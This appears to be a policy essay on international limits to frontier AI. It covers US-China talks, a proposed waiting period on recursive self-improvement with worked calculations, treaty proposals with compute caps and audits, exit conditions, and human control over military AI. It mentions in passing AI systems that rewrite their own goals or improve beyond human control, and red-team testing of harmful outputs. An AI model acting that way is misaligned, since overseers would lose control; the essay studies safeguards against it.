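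But the dialogue may already be behind schedule. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen in November, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The article, which draws on South China Morning Post reporting, calls the status of both the dialogue and the channel unclear.

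After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

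TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but it can't do much to restrain either side until it is in writing.

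Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement is still a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

Two other arrangements are even further from a limit on development. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian uses. They resemble the scientific reports and conferences under the climate treaties, and neither can restrict anyone. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so it will reduce harm only if the companies follow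 it. Neither arrangement affects outcomes yet, though a shared account of the risks and a supply of experienced auditors would make a stricter agreement easier to run.

### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

Some people building frontier AI now ask for more than their governments have agreed to. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly supported him.

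In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave their "default path", according to VOA. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for American legislation. Such legislation may have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The principles include tests and audits, outside evaluators and a halt to development when a model crosses certain thresholds, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

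The newest idea in the essay is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. A developer that finished a substantially more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a public authority could extend considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

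A simple calculation shows what such a rule would do. Suppose the next model requires 240 days of research at the old pace, and using the new model makes research *k* times as fast. A developer that has to wait *w* days works at the old pace during the wait and at the faster pace afterwards, so

time to the next model = *w* + (240 − *w*)/*k*.

| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
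|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 192 days | 195 days | 210 days |
| 2 times | 120 days | 127 days | 165 days |
| 10 times | 24 days | 37 days | 105 days |

The rule would barely slow a developer while AI speeds up research only slightly. If AI made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would make the next model take more than four times as long as it would without the wait. However fast research became, the next model would take at least 90 days. The rule is attractive for a late agreement because it would put the tightest limit on the kind of progress people fear most and would not affect existing customers.

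Developers could still avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several that are each too small to trigger it, or by claiming that an older model did the work. Someone inside the company would have to check for this, which is one reason Amodei also wants outside evaluators.

Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version voluntarily. Punto Informatico reports that it will wait 14 days and that six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, have had much the same access to new models as employees since mid-October. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. It has moved some staff to safety and security work and plans to move another 100, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

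A six-week delay would help a little. In the earlier example of a dangerous capability and its safeguards, it would raise the chance of having the safeguards ready in time by about 2 percentage points, unless a competitor built the capability on the original date. Altman has said that OpenAI's slowdown hurt it competitively, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary delays will get much longer without a common rule.

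### Objections in Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI on principle. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports.

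This reflects a reasonable worry that the United States could lose its lead if American companies obeyed a treaty that Chinese companies secretly broke. Methods for detecting such cheating are still immature. The worry is a stronger argument against giving an international body power over American companies than against a narrow deal with China that either side could leave. Trump's promise of joint guardrails suggests that he sees the difference. He could also veto the kind of law Amodei wants.

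Senior Chinese experts object to a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount", The Free Press Journal reports. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. This is a fair criticism of rules written by the leading companies. Gong added that civil aviation has kept innovating under strict safety rules.

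China is open to some rules on AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House. He also wants the UN to take a leading role in regulation. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Amodei's speed limit is aimed at a similar danger. An agreement on such systems therefore looks more realistic than one on the overall pace of AI.

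Amodei accepts that his proposal has a limit. He wrote in September that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than the American lead. With a seven-month lead, American developers could work at half speed for 14 months, or at three-quarters speed for 28 months, before Chinese developers working at full speed caught up. With a four-month lead, they would have 8 or 16 months. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

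Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts that any lead over China would be enough for the United States to feel comfortable slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be and getting no clear answer. Tests have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down. Qian's evidence comes partly from conversations on one trip, but the problem is real, because the United States can't meet a condition that nobody has defined. Setting a number for the required lead in advance would help, as would a treaty that slowed both countries.

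Widening the lead may also make such a treaty harder to reach. China has little reason to accept equal limits while American export controls keep its developers behind, since the limits would preserve its disadvantage. Japan, facing a similar choice in 1922, accepted a smaller navy only in return for limits on American and British bases.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. The meeting in Shenzhen largely supports him, since it added only an unwritten understanding and a promise of further talks. But McGuire was describing current relations, and a serious accident could change what both governments would accept, as Leicht expects. They would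 need to have a proposal ready by then that they could adopt quickly.

### Two proposals for binding limits

The milder of the two leading proposals, which Scholefield and colleagues call a conditional AI safety treaty, would let frontier development continue under supervision. Developers that wanted to train a model with more than a set amount of compute would have to accept audits of the model, their information security and their decision-making. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

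The hardest question for such a network is whether it must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help someone build a weapon, but one that passes may not be able to either, because answering questions is easier than laboratory work. If the network could act only on proof of danger, it would often act too late. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would make developers prove that a model is safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that, so this rule could turn supervision into a ban.

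As a middle way, the researcher Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would provide much better evidence than a quiz but would be slower.

The stricter proposal comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Their 2025 draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of many smaller ones. Member countries, led by the United States and China, would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify.

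Developers have already passed the compute limits in some proposed agreements. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with almost six times the compute that the draft would allow. Some earlier proposals would permit models trained with more than 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations only in a joint international laboratory, a restriction that would now cover models companies already sell. A treaty with such limits would therefore take existing business away from developers, whereas a few years earlier it would mostly have prevented models that nobody had built yet.

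The plan also depends on the ban on research. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could build a model as good as Kimi K2.5 within the limit after about 19 months. But the ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips, and many more people would resent it.

Either treaty could affect how AI develops. The conditional treaty would do so only if its auditors were willing and able to stop a company that had already spent billions of dollars on a model. The stricter treaty would depend less on anyone's judgement about a particular model, but governments would have to be much more frightened to sign it.

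The proposals also differ on enforcement. Some writers rely on sanctions and loss of reputation, as most treaties do. Others, as Finke explains, imagine that members would hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. This would be a far stronger penalty than anything in the climate treaties, but the equipment does not exist at the scale needed, and a government might fear that a rival would use its key as a weapon.

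### How a limit would end

Governments may refuse a temporary limit if they suspect it will be permanent, or if it would end before the danger has passed. Finke looked for guidance in eight cases, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the ozone treaties, the Paris Agreement and several agreements on nuclear and biological weapons. None specifies what the parties must achieve before the whole treaty can end. They mostly cover how a country can leave.

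Withdrawing from arms control treaties has often caused trouble. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against new threats. Both treaties let a country withdraw over "extraordinary events" and judge for itself what counts as one.

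Finke compares several conditions for relaxing an AI limit. The ratings in the table are Finke's own judgements of how accurately each condition would track the danger, how easily members could verify it and how much freedom it would leave them.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
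| A member reports extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety and preparedness have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium |

The most accurate condition is also the hardest to define. Scher and colleagues want an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. Members could ask a council of experts to decide when these conditions are met. But a government might weigh unemployment or military risks differently from the council and reject its decision.

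Tests can mislead too. In one study that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

A period without accidents would also be weak evidence, because models that are safe under the limit may differ from those developers would build without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

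Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Members could leave with four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 agreements an earlier study examined. Finke would drop the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

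Finke's plan copies the ozone treaties but changes the order. The Vienna Convention began with research and left limits for later, whereas Finke would impose limits at once and decide later when they should end. This makes sense for a technology that develops quickly, because governments could act before settling every scientific question.

A temporary limit's weakest point is how it handles disagreement among its members. If an extension requires everyone's consent, a country that wants to race again can refuse and let the limit expire. If the limit instead continues until everyone agrees to lift it, one frightened or opportunistic country can hold back the rest. Finke mentions letting a smaller group of members decide. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote would be a useful precedent, though the United States and China would both probably insist on a veto.

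If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would also weaken by a factor of 243 over those five years. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could meanwhile buy chips and prepare larger training runs, so capability might jump suddenly when it ended. Members would therefore need the power to tighten the cap during the agreement and to raise it in small steps afterwards.

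### Choices that are still open

A late agreement could still affect several important choices about AI, even though governments can't make people forget how to train a large model and are unlikely to close most of the data centres that companies have built.

| Choice | What an agreement would restrict | Who would have to join |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly AI takes over AI research | Using a new model to build its successors before outsiders have tested it | The United States and China, then any other country with a frontier developer |
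| What developers release, and to whom | Publishing the parameters of models with certain dangerous abilities | Every country with a developer near the frontier, especially China |
| Military uses | Starting major operations or using nuclear weapons without a human decision | The United States, China and Russia, then other military powers |
| Who shares the gains | The power of leading countries to keep access and profits for themselves | The countries that host frontier developers and chip makers |

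Limiting how fast AI takes over AI research is probably the best way for a late agreement to change the outcome. Few organisations have enough compute to automate that research, so few countries would have to join. Companies could keep selling their current models, so most customers would have no reason to oppose the limit. Experts close to both governments already worry about systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Xue Lan, who moderated the forum in Hong Kong, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A rule should therefore require the wait after every major improvement, even when the developer believes the new model is safe.

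An agreement could not recall models whose parameters developers have already published, but it could prevent the release of more dangerous ones. Restricting release would also make the agreement's other limits last longer, because outsiders could no longer build on the members' newest work. If members published their models a year later than they do now, outsiders who depend on them would start a year further behind.

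*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China uses open-source AI to win influence in other countries. China would therefore give up a lot under such a rule, and it might want better access to chips in return. Developers could keep publishing less capable models, which would preserve many of the benefits for researchers and poorer countries.

On military uses of AI, the two governments could start with nuclear weapons, because neither gains much from letting software decide whether to use them. Russia would also have to join, and it already takes part in talks with both governments about reducing nuclear risks. A wider rule for ordinary operations would be harder to write. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and recognise objects in drone footage, and Bessent's formula doesn't specify whether a person must approve each attack or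 only the operation as a whole.

Human approval can also become a formality. If software proposed 300 targets a day and one officer reviewed them over ten hours, each target would get two minutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. An agreement would therefore have to specify what the reviewer must know and how much time each review must take, though rivals would struggle to verify either during a war.

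Sharing the gains from AI could make the other limits easier to accept, because a country has less reason to race if it expects to get medicines, access to models or a share of the profits even when another country leads. The Montreal Protocol's fund brought in China and India in a similar way.

Current policy points in the opposite direction. KJZZ reports that Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. The two main treaty proposals do not settle the matter either, since Scholefield and colleagues leave global inequality outside the scope of theirs. A promise to share would be most useful if other countries obtained it before one country gained a lasting military or economic lead from AI, because afterwards they would have little power to make it share. Without such a lead, this choice may be less urgent than the others, since governments can usually redistribute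 wealth later through taxes and aid.
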